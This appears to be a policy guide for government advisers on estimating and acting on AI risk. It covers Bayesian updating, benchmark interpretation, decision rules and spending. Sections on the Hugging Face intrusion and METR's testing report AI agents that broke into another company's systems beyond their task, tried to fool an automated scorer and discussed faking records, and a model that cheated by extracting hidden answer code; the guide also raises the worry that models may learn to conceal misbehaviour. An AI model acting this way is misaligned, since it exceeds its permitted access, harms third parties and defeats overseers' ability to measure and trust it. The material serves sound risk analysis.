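The mean depends mostly on the most worried adviser's estimate. The geometric mean of odds depends heavily on the least worried adviser's, and it triples when she moves from one in a million to one in a thousand. Yet most people would use either figure to mean "very unlikely", and few could say why they chose one over the other. The median is unaffected by such changes at either extreme, but it depends on which advisers the department invites. If the department invited three more people who agreed with the middle sceptic, the median would fall to 0.12 per cent. Three more who agreed with the middle concerned adviser would raise it to 20 per cent.

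None of these figures estimates what experts in general believe, because the study's organisers chose people who disagreed. The mean is the right figure if the department thinks each adviser is equally likely to be right, as in the example of the bridge that may be cracked. The median fairly describes a group chosen without regard to its members' opinions, and it did well on the tournament's short-run questions. The geometric mean of odds is safest when nobody has given a figure extremely close to zero. Whichever figure the department chooses, it should also show the minister all six estimates.

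## Updating on incidents, test results and benchmark scores

A department that has estimated the risk from AI will soon have to decide whether to change its estimate, because news about AI arrives every week. Most of this news should change the estimate somewhat, though commentators tend to say that it changes everything or nothing. An adviser can work out roughly how large the change should be.

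### The likelihood ratio

The adviser has to judge how probable the news would be if the worrying hypothesis were true, and how probable if it were false. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. Suppose the hypothesis is that developers will be unable to control advanced AI, and testers report that a system has switched off its own monitoring. If she thinks the chance of such a report appearing this year was 30 per cent under the hypothesis and 10 per cent otherwise, the ratio is 3. News with a ratio of 1 is not evidence either way, and news with a ratio below 1 is evidence against the hypothesis.

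To use the ratio, she turns her earlier probability into odds, multiplies the odds by the ratio, and turns the result back into a probability. Here is the same report in the hands of two advisers who started far apart:

| | Sceptical adviser | Concerned adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 1% | 20% |
| Odds before | 1 to 99 | 1 to 4 |
| Odds after, with a ratio of 3 | 3 to 99 | 3 to 4 |
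| Probability after | 2.9% | 42.9% |

Both advisers accepted the report, agreed on its strength and did the arithmetic correctly, yet the gap between their estimates has grown from 19 percentage points to 40. The sceptic has nearly tripled her estimate, though a minister who sees the gap widen may suspect her of ignoring the evidence. The sceptic would need five independent reports of this strength, including this one, before she thought the hypothesis more likely than not.

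If the year passes without such a report, both advisers should lower their estimates slightly. The chance of no report was 70 per cent if the hypothesis is true and 90 per cent if it is false, a ratio of about 0.78, which takes the concerned adviser from 20 per cent to 16. Beforehand, she therefore faces a small chance of a large rise and a large chance of a small fall, and on average these cancel out. This means that if every possible piece of news would raise her estimate, she has made a mistake.

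People most often go wrong by asking only whether the news fits their hypothesis. The theory that AI will escape human control predicts that AI systems will cheat on tests, but so does the more ordinary theory that developers reward high scores and models find shortcuts. If both theories make cheating almost certain, seeing it gives an adviser little reason to prefer either, however alarming the details are.

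### Writing down the evidence in advance

People find it hard to judge how surprising a result is after learning it, so the adviser should record her two probabilities beforehand, with a date and a precise description of what would count. She should include developments that would lower her estimate as well as ones that would raise it. An official who can name only developments that would raise her estimate isn't ready to learn from evidence in either direction.

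*Think Fast*, a study using data up to April 2026, shows the benefit of publishing forecasts. Its researchers measured the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete in half of its attempts without writing out its reasoning. This matters for safety because supervisors can read an AI's reasoning only if it is written out. The researchers' median prediction was that the figure could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and they expected about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* then put OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026 at probably 15 to 40 minutes. That estimate is rough because the model solved nearly everything in the test, but the forecast was plainly too slow. Since the researchers had published it, nobody has to argue about what they expected.

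### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other organisations. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, but nobody had told the agents to break into Hugging Face, and OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, though some refused.

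Accounts of the agents' motive differ. In July Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for answers to their test, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also names the search for solutions as a main cause. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Many had impossible tasks, and they wrongly believed the scorer would check their method as well as their answer. METR's version is somewhat more worrying, because planning to deceive an examiner is closer to what people fear from advanced AI than copying an answer.

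The incident supports some steps of an argument about loss of control much better than others:

| Step | What the incident adds |
|---|---|
| AI agents carry out long plans that nobody gave them | Strong support: hundreds of agents divided up the work over several days |
| They gain access that nobody meant them to have | Strong support for models tested with reduced safeguards, weaker for ordinary products |
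| The people responsible fail to notice | Some support: OpenAI staff saw early signs in late May, but the company linked its agents to the attack only on 20 July |
| The agents deceive their human supervisors | Little: the agents that discussed faking their records wanted to fool the automated scorer |
| People cannot stop them | Untouched: OpenAI began halting the tests on the day an alert exposed the activity |
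| The harm becomes global and permanent | Untouched |

A model may behave differently in a test than in a product. OpenAI found that its products' standard settings could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. It also calculated that its current monitoring system, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI produced both findings itself after the breach, so an adviser should want someone outside the company to repeat them.

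An official can use the incident to update the probabilities Carlsmith gave his six premises. It bears most directly on the third, that it is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways, to which he gave 40 per cent. If she thinks the incident was twice as likely if that premise is true as if it is false, the 40 per cent rises to 57 and the product of all six rises from 5.1 to 7.3 per cent. She may also want to lower the probability of a later premise, because OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards, which suggests that companies can react to a disaster much smaller than the one Carlsmith describes.

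Timnit Gebru and Emily M. Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry, argue in *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな* that the hacking incidents were fundamentally security failures, and that talk of runaway models shifts responsibility from companies to their products. They are right about responsibility, and OpenAI admits that it left safeguards off. But poor security explains only how the agents got out, not why they kept attacking another company's computers. One of the METR investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot, which is easier to support than the investigator's further claim that it might be the last.

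Some of the most important questions are still open. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. Its own inquiry at OpenAI covered neither question. The three investigators spent six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They also did not examine whether the agents under investigation could copy themselves or avoid being shut down, which was part of the best crux in the 2023 study of sceptics and concerned experts.

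### Three time horizons for one model

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are. It doesn't mean the AI can work unsupervised for that long, and when AI agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

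In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
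| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not regard any of the three figures as robust. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure is roughly the same as that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

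A journalist could report any of these numbers accurately. The lowest is the best guide to what the model can do within the rules, while the highest shows how much it could appear to achieve if nobody checked for cheating. If a department has promised to act when a horizon passes 40 hours, whether it must act depends on the scoring rule, so it should choose the rule before it sees the score. The frequent cheating is better established than any of the horizons, and it is evidence on a separate question, whether the model follows its instructions.

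Even without cheating, a single time-horizon estimate is rough. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent (METR, 2026). In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any single estimate, although ErnestScribbler could not rule out that stronger human testers had taken the harder tasks, which might distort the trend too.

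Equal proportional increases in AI time horizons do not represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

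### Two scores on one day

On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. The foundation explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it ran the model with two harnesses, the software that passes information to a model and manages its memory. The model scored 62.7 per cent with a standard harness that works the same way for every company's model, and 99.9 per cent with one that used memory features designed by OpenAI.

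Someone who sees the two numbers in separate articles might think the model had improved by 37 points. To compare Astra with a rival, an adviser should use 62.7. If she wants to know what the model can do with a good harness, 99.9 is more relevant, since companies and criminals will not restrict themselves to a standard one. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score was about 0.5 per cent. The increase to either score is strong evidence of rapid progress on this kind of puzzle, but much weaker evidence about whether AI can run a company or evade its operators. The foundation does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

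### Reading a test as the world

METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a computer can score them. Most jobs are messier. METR also warns that a two-hour task is one that takes a newcomer two hours, and that an employee who knows the project might need much less time.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates what share of the company's real research tasks agents could complete alone. Between March and October 2026, that share rose from 23 to 46 per cent for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13 to 35 per cent for four-to-eight-hour tasks. These figures suggest a 50 per cent horizon of about three hours, well below the 11.3 hours that METR's strictest scoring gave an older OpenAI model. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data of this kind to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do at work, and that the gap is widening. He is right that they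 badly overstate it. But the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, which should not reassure anyone who fears rapid progress, even if the rate began lower than the charts implied.

METR has since tried to make its tests more realistic. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. The update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. An adviser who believes that AI will soon direct its own research should count these results against her view, at least for the models METR tested.

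Two weeks earlier, METR had published a study that points the other way. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports its main finding, that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff who used the company's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. Treating that estimate as the speed-up in AI progress would overstate the speed-up about sixfold.

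Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. An adviser therefore has to treat the conclusion as testimony and ask how likely METR would be to reach it if AI had made little difference. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes wishful thinking less likely. He had already expected one, so he was right to change his view only slightly.

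In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards the view that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately towards the view that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. He argued that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later, even though it had not done so yet. A department that keeps one number for "AI risk" cannot record this distinction.

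### A trial with laboratory novices

Many people fear that AI will help amateurs make biological weapons. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested part of this fear with a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave practical tasks to 153 people with little laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use AI models. The primary endpoint, chosen beforehand as the main result, was completion of the core tasks, and the groups did not differ significantly on it. Of those with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without.

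These percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, a trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The result is still evidence against a doubling, because those counts are about 2.6 times more probable if AI made no difference than if it doubled the rate, a likelihood ratio of about 0.4 for doubling. Someone who had thought these two possibilities equally likely should now put a doubling at about 28 per cent.

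Other results from the trial point slightly the other way. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, though not significantly on any. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore compatible with AI having slightly hindered people or having more than doubled their chances of success.

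How far this result applies to the models of late 2026 depends on why the novices failed. If they lacked manual skills that nobody can learn from text, better models may not help much and the result should largely still hold. If the advice was poor, or the novices didn't know what to ask, newer models could change the outcome. An adviser who cannot tell which explanation is right should move her ratio for current models closer to 1, perhaps to 0.8, which would lower her probability from 50 per cent to 44. The trial also left out trained scientists, who might gain more from AI than novices do. No one appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models, which would be far more useful than further argument about this one.

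### Counting one event many times

Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion on the 16th, OpenAI admitted its part on the 21st, and the OpenAI and METR reports followed on 26 August. Each announcement produced headlines. If an official treated five of those headlines as separate pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, she would multiply her odds by 243 and raise her probability from 1 per cent to 71 per cent. Because the headlines all describe one event, the correct calculation multiplies the odds by 3 only once, which gives 2.9 per cent, and then adjusts for any new facts in the later reports.

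Separate events can also provide overlapping evidence. In both GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in June and the July intrusion, OpenAI models broke rules to get a better score. An adviser who had already concluded in June that such models cheat persistently should have been less surprised by the intrusion and changed her mind less because of it.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes three prominent people whose recent warnings were unusually urgent, and identifies METR's study of Anthropic as the most influential new evidence behind the growing alarm. To the extent that their alarm comes from that study, an official who has already taken the study into account should not count their warnings as additional evidence.

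### Moving the goalposts

A sceptic moves the goalposts when she cites a failed test as proof that AI lacks some ability, then calls the test meaningless once AI passes it. Someone who fears AI does the same when he counts every passed test as a step towards catastrophe and dismisses every failure by saying the next model will do better. Each new excuse may be sound, but the habit is clear when no result ever counts against the person's view.

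Changing a test can still be right. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and it added longer tasks in November. The reason for that change would have held whatever the new tasks showed. When someone objects to a result, a reviewer can ask whether that person would have raised the same objection if the result had gone the other way.

METR's reading of misbehaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol is a harder case. In June, METR found some reassurance in how openly the model misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. It added that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to hide their misbehaviour. The July intrusion weakened the reassurance, since OpenAI's monitors had not been watching those tests. The worry about hiding is reasonable, but it means a fall in incidents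 could come from safer models or from better concealment. A department that shares the worry should write down now which findings would distinguish the two. METR thinks ordinary testing before release cannot do this, and that investigators would need deep access to a company's internal systems. Until someone has that access, the department should treat a fall in incidents as weak evidence of safety, not as proof of danger.

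## Choosing a policy when the probabilities are disputed

After a year of reading the same evidence, one adviser may still put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and another at 20 per cent. The minister has to choose a policy anyway. She can use a decision rule, a fixed way of comparing options. Some rules need no probabilities, but different rules can lead to different choices, and all of them depend on what she assumes her policies would achieve.

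### Three policies and three futures

Decision theorists usually begin with a table in which each row is an action, each column is a way the world might turn out, and each cell gives the consequence of that action in that world (Helgeson 2018, *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*). The losses below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Policy | AI is harmless | AI does serious harm | AI is catastrophic |
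|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 40 | 1,000 |
| Prepare in stages | 10 | 20 | 400 |
| Halt early | 100 | 60 | 100 |

Carrying on means leaving AI to existing law. Preparing in stages means funding monitoring and better defences now, and adding restrictions if the evidence gets worse. Halting early means stopping the development of more capable systems at once. This results in a loss of 100 whether AI would have been harmless or catastrophic, because people give up its benefits in both cases. They avoid a catastrophe only in the second case.

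The minister finds a policy's expected loss by multiplying its loss in each future by the probability of that future and adding the results. Suppose she gives serious harm a 20 per cent chance and catastrophe 1 per cent, which leaves 79 per cent for the harmless future. Carrying on then has an expected loss of 18 (0.2 × 40 + 0.01 × 1,000), preparing in stages 15.9, and halting 92. If she keeps serious harm at 20 per cent and varies the chance of catastrophe, carrying on is best below about 0.7 per cent, preparing in stages from there to about 20.5 per cent, and halting above that.

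To choose a policy by expected loss, the minister only has to decide which side of two thresholds the probability is on, and the thresholds are about thirty times apart. This weakens the main objection to the method, which is that it requires probabilities nobody can justify. Of the six advisers whose estimates the department averaged earlier, the two at 0.12 per cent or lower should favour carrying on, the three between 2 and 20 per cent should favour staged preparation, and the one at 55 per cent should favour a halt. The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds differed by a factor of almost 18, yet staged preparation has the lowest expected loss under all three. A small change in the assumed losses could end that agreement. If the loss from preparation in the harmless future were 12 instead of 10, the lower threshold would rise to about 0.9 per cent, and carrying on would be the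 better choice at the geometric mean of 0.75 per cent.

Minimax loss uses no probabilities. The minister compares the worst result in each row (1,000, 400 and 100) and picks the policy with the smallest, which is the halt. The main objection to the rule is that she would pick the halt even if everyone agreed that the chance of catastrophe was one in a billion, though halting would then have an expected loss of 92 and carrying on only 8. The rule also gives great influence to whoever imagines the worst case. If an adviser pointed out that a halt might start a war with a loss of 1,500, the recommendation would change, however unlikely the war.

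Minimax regret is a less pessimistic rule. A policy's regret in a given future is its loss minus the loss of the best policy for that future. The minister picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

| Policy | Harmless | Serious | Catastrophic | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 20 | 900 | 900 |
| Prepare in stages | 10 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Halt early | 100 | 40 | 0 | 100 |

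This rule also favours the halt, even though it counts the regret of having been too cautious. The standard objection to the rule is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the recommendation. Suppose a colleague proposes a fourth policy, subsidising faster development, which gains 250 if AI is harmless and loses 100 and 2,000 in the other two futures. Its largest regret is 1,900, so the minister, following the rule, rejects it. But adding it raises the halt's regret in the harmless future from 100 to 350, while the largest regret of staged preparation stays at 300. Under the rule, the minister should therefore switch from halting to preparing because of a proposal she has already rejected.

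### When the halt works badly

All these calculations assume that a halt prevents the catastrophe, but it might fail. Developers could move to countries without a ban, or a government could continue in secret while more careful laboratories stopped. Suppose these possibilities raise the halt's loss in the catastrophic future from 100 to 700.

Staged preparation is then the best policy under all three rules. Its worst loss is 400, compared with 700 for the halt and 1,000 for carrying on. Its largest regret is 10, compared with 300 and 600. Its expected loss is the lowest whenever the chance of catastrophe exceeds about 0.7 per cent, and a halt is never best by that rule. The advisers who put the chance at 2 per cent and 55 per cent now agree on the policy, though neither has changed her estimate.

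A dispute about whether a policy works can therefore matter as much as a dispute about the risk. If a halt fails moderately often, so that its catastrophic loss is 350, minimax loss still favours halting but minimax regret favours preparing. The choice also depends on how well preparation works. If preparing would reduce the catastrophic loss only from 1,000 to 900, and the halt works as first described, then preparing is best only when the chance of catastrophe is between about 3.6 and 9 per cent. A department that has already commissioned several expert surveys on the probability would probably learn more from studying whether a halt could hold and whether its preparations would help.

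Helgeson points out that decision rules apply only once someone has listed the options, divided up the possible futures and filled in the consequences. Theorists have mostly studied the choice of rule, although much can go wrong in drawing up the table. A real decision would need more than three policies and three futures.

### The precautionary principle

Many governments would apply the precautionary principle, which has versions of very different strength. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Hardly anyone disputes this, and it would allow any policy in the table except, perhaps, carrying on. A strong version requires whoever proposes a risky activity to show beforehand that it is safe. No developer can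 yet show this for AI much more capable than today's, so the strong version seems to require a halt.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including doing nothing. A ministry that bans an AI system because it might help terrorists make a virus may be banning a system that would detect the next epidemic, so nobody can show that the ban is safe either. Sunstein thinks people find the principle helpful only because they notice some risks and overlook others, usually the risks of the option they already prefer.

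The economist W. Kip Viscusi raises a different objection, that precaution against poorly understood risks can make people less safe. Consider a factory with a machine that injures two in every thousand workers each year. The factory can replace it with a new machine that is equally likely to injure none or four. The expected number of injuries in the first year is the same for both. But if the new machine turns out to be dangerous, the factory can go back to the old one after a year. Over ten years it should expect about 11 injuries per thousand workers if it tries the new machine and 20 if it doesn't. Viscusi therefore advises regulators to take advantage of uncertainty when they can learn from it, for instance by investing a little at a time.

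The factory's advantage depends on being able to go back. If the dangerous version of the machine destroyed the factory in the first year, the owners would learn nothing they could use. Sunstein allows for such cases in *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), where he defends eliminating the worst case when the probabilities are truly unknown, the worst case is disastrous and removing it does not require giving up too much. This is a sensible limit on precaution, but the minister still faces the same dispute over how bad a halt would be and whether it would remove the worst case.

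### Pascal's mugging and the 1 per cent risk

Critics of long-range AI policy often mention another problem with expected loss. In a story the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2009, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to pay him back many times the amount the next day. Pascal thinks the man is almost certainly lying. The mugger raises the promised reward, and because he can name any number, he can always outweigh Pascal's doubts. If Pascal maximises expected value, he has to hand over the wallet.

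Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if following it means giving up any certain benefit, however large, for a tiny chance of a large enough one. Maximising expected value is fanatical unless something limits the size of the outcomes. One remedy is to put a ceiling on how bad a loss can be, but a government whose ceiling was a billion deaths would treat eight billion deaths as no worse than one billion. Another is to ignore very small probabilities. A government that ignored every yearly chance below one in 10,000 would never act on a danger with a yearly chance of one in 20,000, even though that danger has about a 0.5 per cent chance of happening within a century. Philosophers have not found a remedy without some drawback of this kind.

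A 1 per cent risk of an AI catastrophe is not this kind of problem, because 1 per cent is not a tiny probability. American flood insurance rules are built around the flood that has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year, and people do not consider it fanatical to insure against one. The argument does not depend on an astronomical loss either. A 1 per cent chance that everyone alive dies amounts to 80 million expected deaths, roughly the number of people who died in the Second World War. The mugger increased the reward whenever Pascal doubted him, but a minister's doubts about AI risk do not change the number of people at stake, which is about eight billion.

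A probability estimate still needs reasons behind it. If a mugger told Pascal that his promise had a 1 per cent chance of being true, Pascal would be right to ask why. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can give good reasons for an estimate of AI risk, the minister lacks evidence, and philosophical remedies for fanaticism won't provide it.

### What reducing the risk is worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) applies ordinary economics to the question without counting future generations. The paper starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. American agencies value an average life at about $10 million when setting safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than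 a year's GDP per head.

How much of this money a country should actually spend depends on what the spending achieves. The main calculation assumes:

- AI poses a single 1 per cent risk of extinction, which arrives at the end of ten years.
- Money can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- People discount the future at 1 per cent a year and give no weight to later generations.

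A 40-year-old with 40 years to live would lose only 30 of them if the disaster came in ten years. With discounting, Jones values those years at about 120 times a year's consumption. Removing the half of the 1 per cent risk that can be removed would therefore be worth 0.6 of a year's income (120 × 0.005). Each further dollar of safety spending removes less risk and costs more in lost consumption. The benefit of another dollar equals its cost when the country spends 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade, which leaves a risk of 0.67 per cent.

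| Change to the assumptions | Worthwhile spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation, as large as the present one, also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent of GDP in about 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent. The runs with zero spending were mostly those where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

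The zero-spending result is important because sceptics' estimates of the risk are near the level where it begins to apply. With the other assumptions unchanged, the model's equations justify no spending if the risk is below about 0.24 per cent. The median sceptic in the 2023 study put the risk at 0.12 per cent, even over most of a century. The random runs underrepresent that view because they treat every risk between 0 and 2 per cent as equally likely, which leaves only a 6 per cent chance of a risk at or below the sceptic's figure. Above the threshold, the justified spending rises steeply. If the 0.38 per cent chance of extinction that superforecasters gave in 2022 all fell within the next decade, the same equations would justify spending about 5 per cent of GDP.

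The model's weakest assumption is how effective the spending would be. Nobody knows whether spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk or hardly any of it, and no government has a list of AI safety projects that could absorb $13,400 per American every year. The model also treats everyone as a single person who pays the cost and gets the whole benefit, whereas a country that paid alone would still face the risk from everyone else's AI. The calculation is therefore a poor guide to the size of a budget, but it is a good argument against the claim that only people who care about the very distant future could want to spend much on the risk.

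### Choices that are hard to undo

The invented table doesn't separate losses that people can repair from losses they can't. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why this difference should affect a decision. A government that is unsure whether to dam a wild valley can build the dam later, but it cannot restore the valley after flooding it. Keeping the choice open has a value of its own, known as option value, so the government may be right to wait even when building the dam looks slightly better today.

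The same reasoning supports caution about AI, because a developer can't recall a model it has published for anyone to download, and nobody can reverse extinction. Jones cites work by Acemoglu and Lensman, who found that it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology when the damage it does is irreversible. But waiting is valuable only if the government can still act once it knows more.

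Suppose, using the same invented losses, that the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent, the chance of serious harm stays at 20 per cent, and a free test next year will show which future is coming. If the minister carries on until then and can still choose any policy with the same losses as now, her expected loss is 9, compared with 31.5 if she starts preparing now. But if a halt next year would come too late to prevent any of the catastrophic loss, waiting has an expected loss of 54. Waiting and preparing now have equal expected losses if a late halt has a 50 per cent chance of working. People who want to wait for better evidence are therefore assuming that a late response would probably succeed, and they should explain why.

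Delay also means that some people die who could have been saved. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes how his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent one in ten of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to around six million more deaths. The delay would save the same number of lives in expectation if it reduced the risk of human extinction by 0.075 percentage points. It would therefore be well worth it if it reduced the risk by a full percentage point, but a terrible mistake if it reduced the risk by only a thousandth of one.

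In lecture slides, Jones (2025) asks how large a one-off risk of killing everyone would be worth taking for AI that speeds up economic growth. If doubling a person's income always adds the same amount to her wellbeing, the answer is 33 per cent. If people who are already rich gain much less from further income, it falls to 2 per cent or lower. But even these more cautious people would accept a risk of about 25 per cent if AI also halved death rates, since for a person who counts only her own survival, dying of cancer is as bad as dying because of AI. Accepting such a risk is consistent with spending heavily on safety, just as a patient may agree to a dangerous operation and still pay a great deal for a better surgeon. A 25 per cent risk would be much harder to defend to anyone who cares whether humanity continues after her own death.

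A slowdown would not necessarily postpone all these benefits. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) argues that most companies are nowhere near using the AI they already have. It cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis showing that generative AI accounted for only 5.7 per cent of working hours by August 2025. The use of AI agents was still in single digits across almost every business function. Firms could spend a slower year reorganising their work. This argument is persuasive for offices but less so for medical research, where a few laboratories using a much better model could make discoveries that thousands of companies using today's models would not.

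Rules can also be hard to undo, as the American limits on irradiated food were. An agency created to license AI would employ people whose jobs depended on licensing, and companies that had already paid for licences might want to keep competitors out. A legislature can put an expiry date on a rule, but it has no comparable way to end dependence on a technology it wrongly left unrestricted. If hospitals and banks come to depend on a type of AI before anyone has tested it properly, they will oppose restricting it, and so will investors who have paid for the data centres.

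### Building resilience or slowing the frontier

Two broad strategies dominate the debate over what governments should do. One is to make society better at withstanding and recovering from harm AI may do, whatever developers build. The other is to slow or stop frontier AI development. Leading supporters of each restated their case in November 2026.

Narayanan and Kapoor explained the reasoning behind the resilience strategy in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they meant that AI resembles transformative technologies like electricity and the internet, rather than a new species that might take over the world. Narayanan told Persuasion in an interview that existential threats are a valid worry, but that the effects of more capable models, good or bad, will take decades because there are so many bottlenecks along the way.

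Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which also announces a new research organisation. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they argue that keeping such models out of dangerous hands, or training them to behave well, cannot be enough. They want a broad set of defences centred on resilience, which they consider the most neglected. They criticise people who treat slower AI progress as the main way to keep society safe, and say these people share the industry's belief that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle in society. They are equally critical of people who use those obstacles to keep institutions unchanged. If slow clinical trials would stop AI from producing cures, for example, they want to find ways to speed up the trials.

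Much of this strategy passes Narayanan and Kapoor's own test for AI policy, because it would be worthwhile even if the long-range risk were negligible. It also doesn't require rival countries to agree on anything.

The strategy has two weaknesses. First, the bottlenecks that slow useful AI may not slow harmful AI, since attackers don't have to spend years fitting a model into established procedures, as a bank does. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, did so without any organisation first having to change how it worked. Second, the strategy relies on institutions to build defences, and if Kapoor and colleagues are right that institutions change slowly, the defences may arrive after the dangers. They partly concede this when they write that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time to shape technology's impacts".

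The case for pacing starts from that need for time. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in his September essay that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He warned that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Researchers can learn this from today's models, so he believes an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

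Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a stop or a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because the benefits are large, and because he thinks careful developers can make the risks very small. He proposes laws based on five principles, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes in detail:

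- Companies would have to assess the risks before they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
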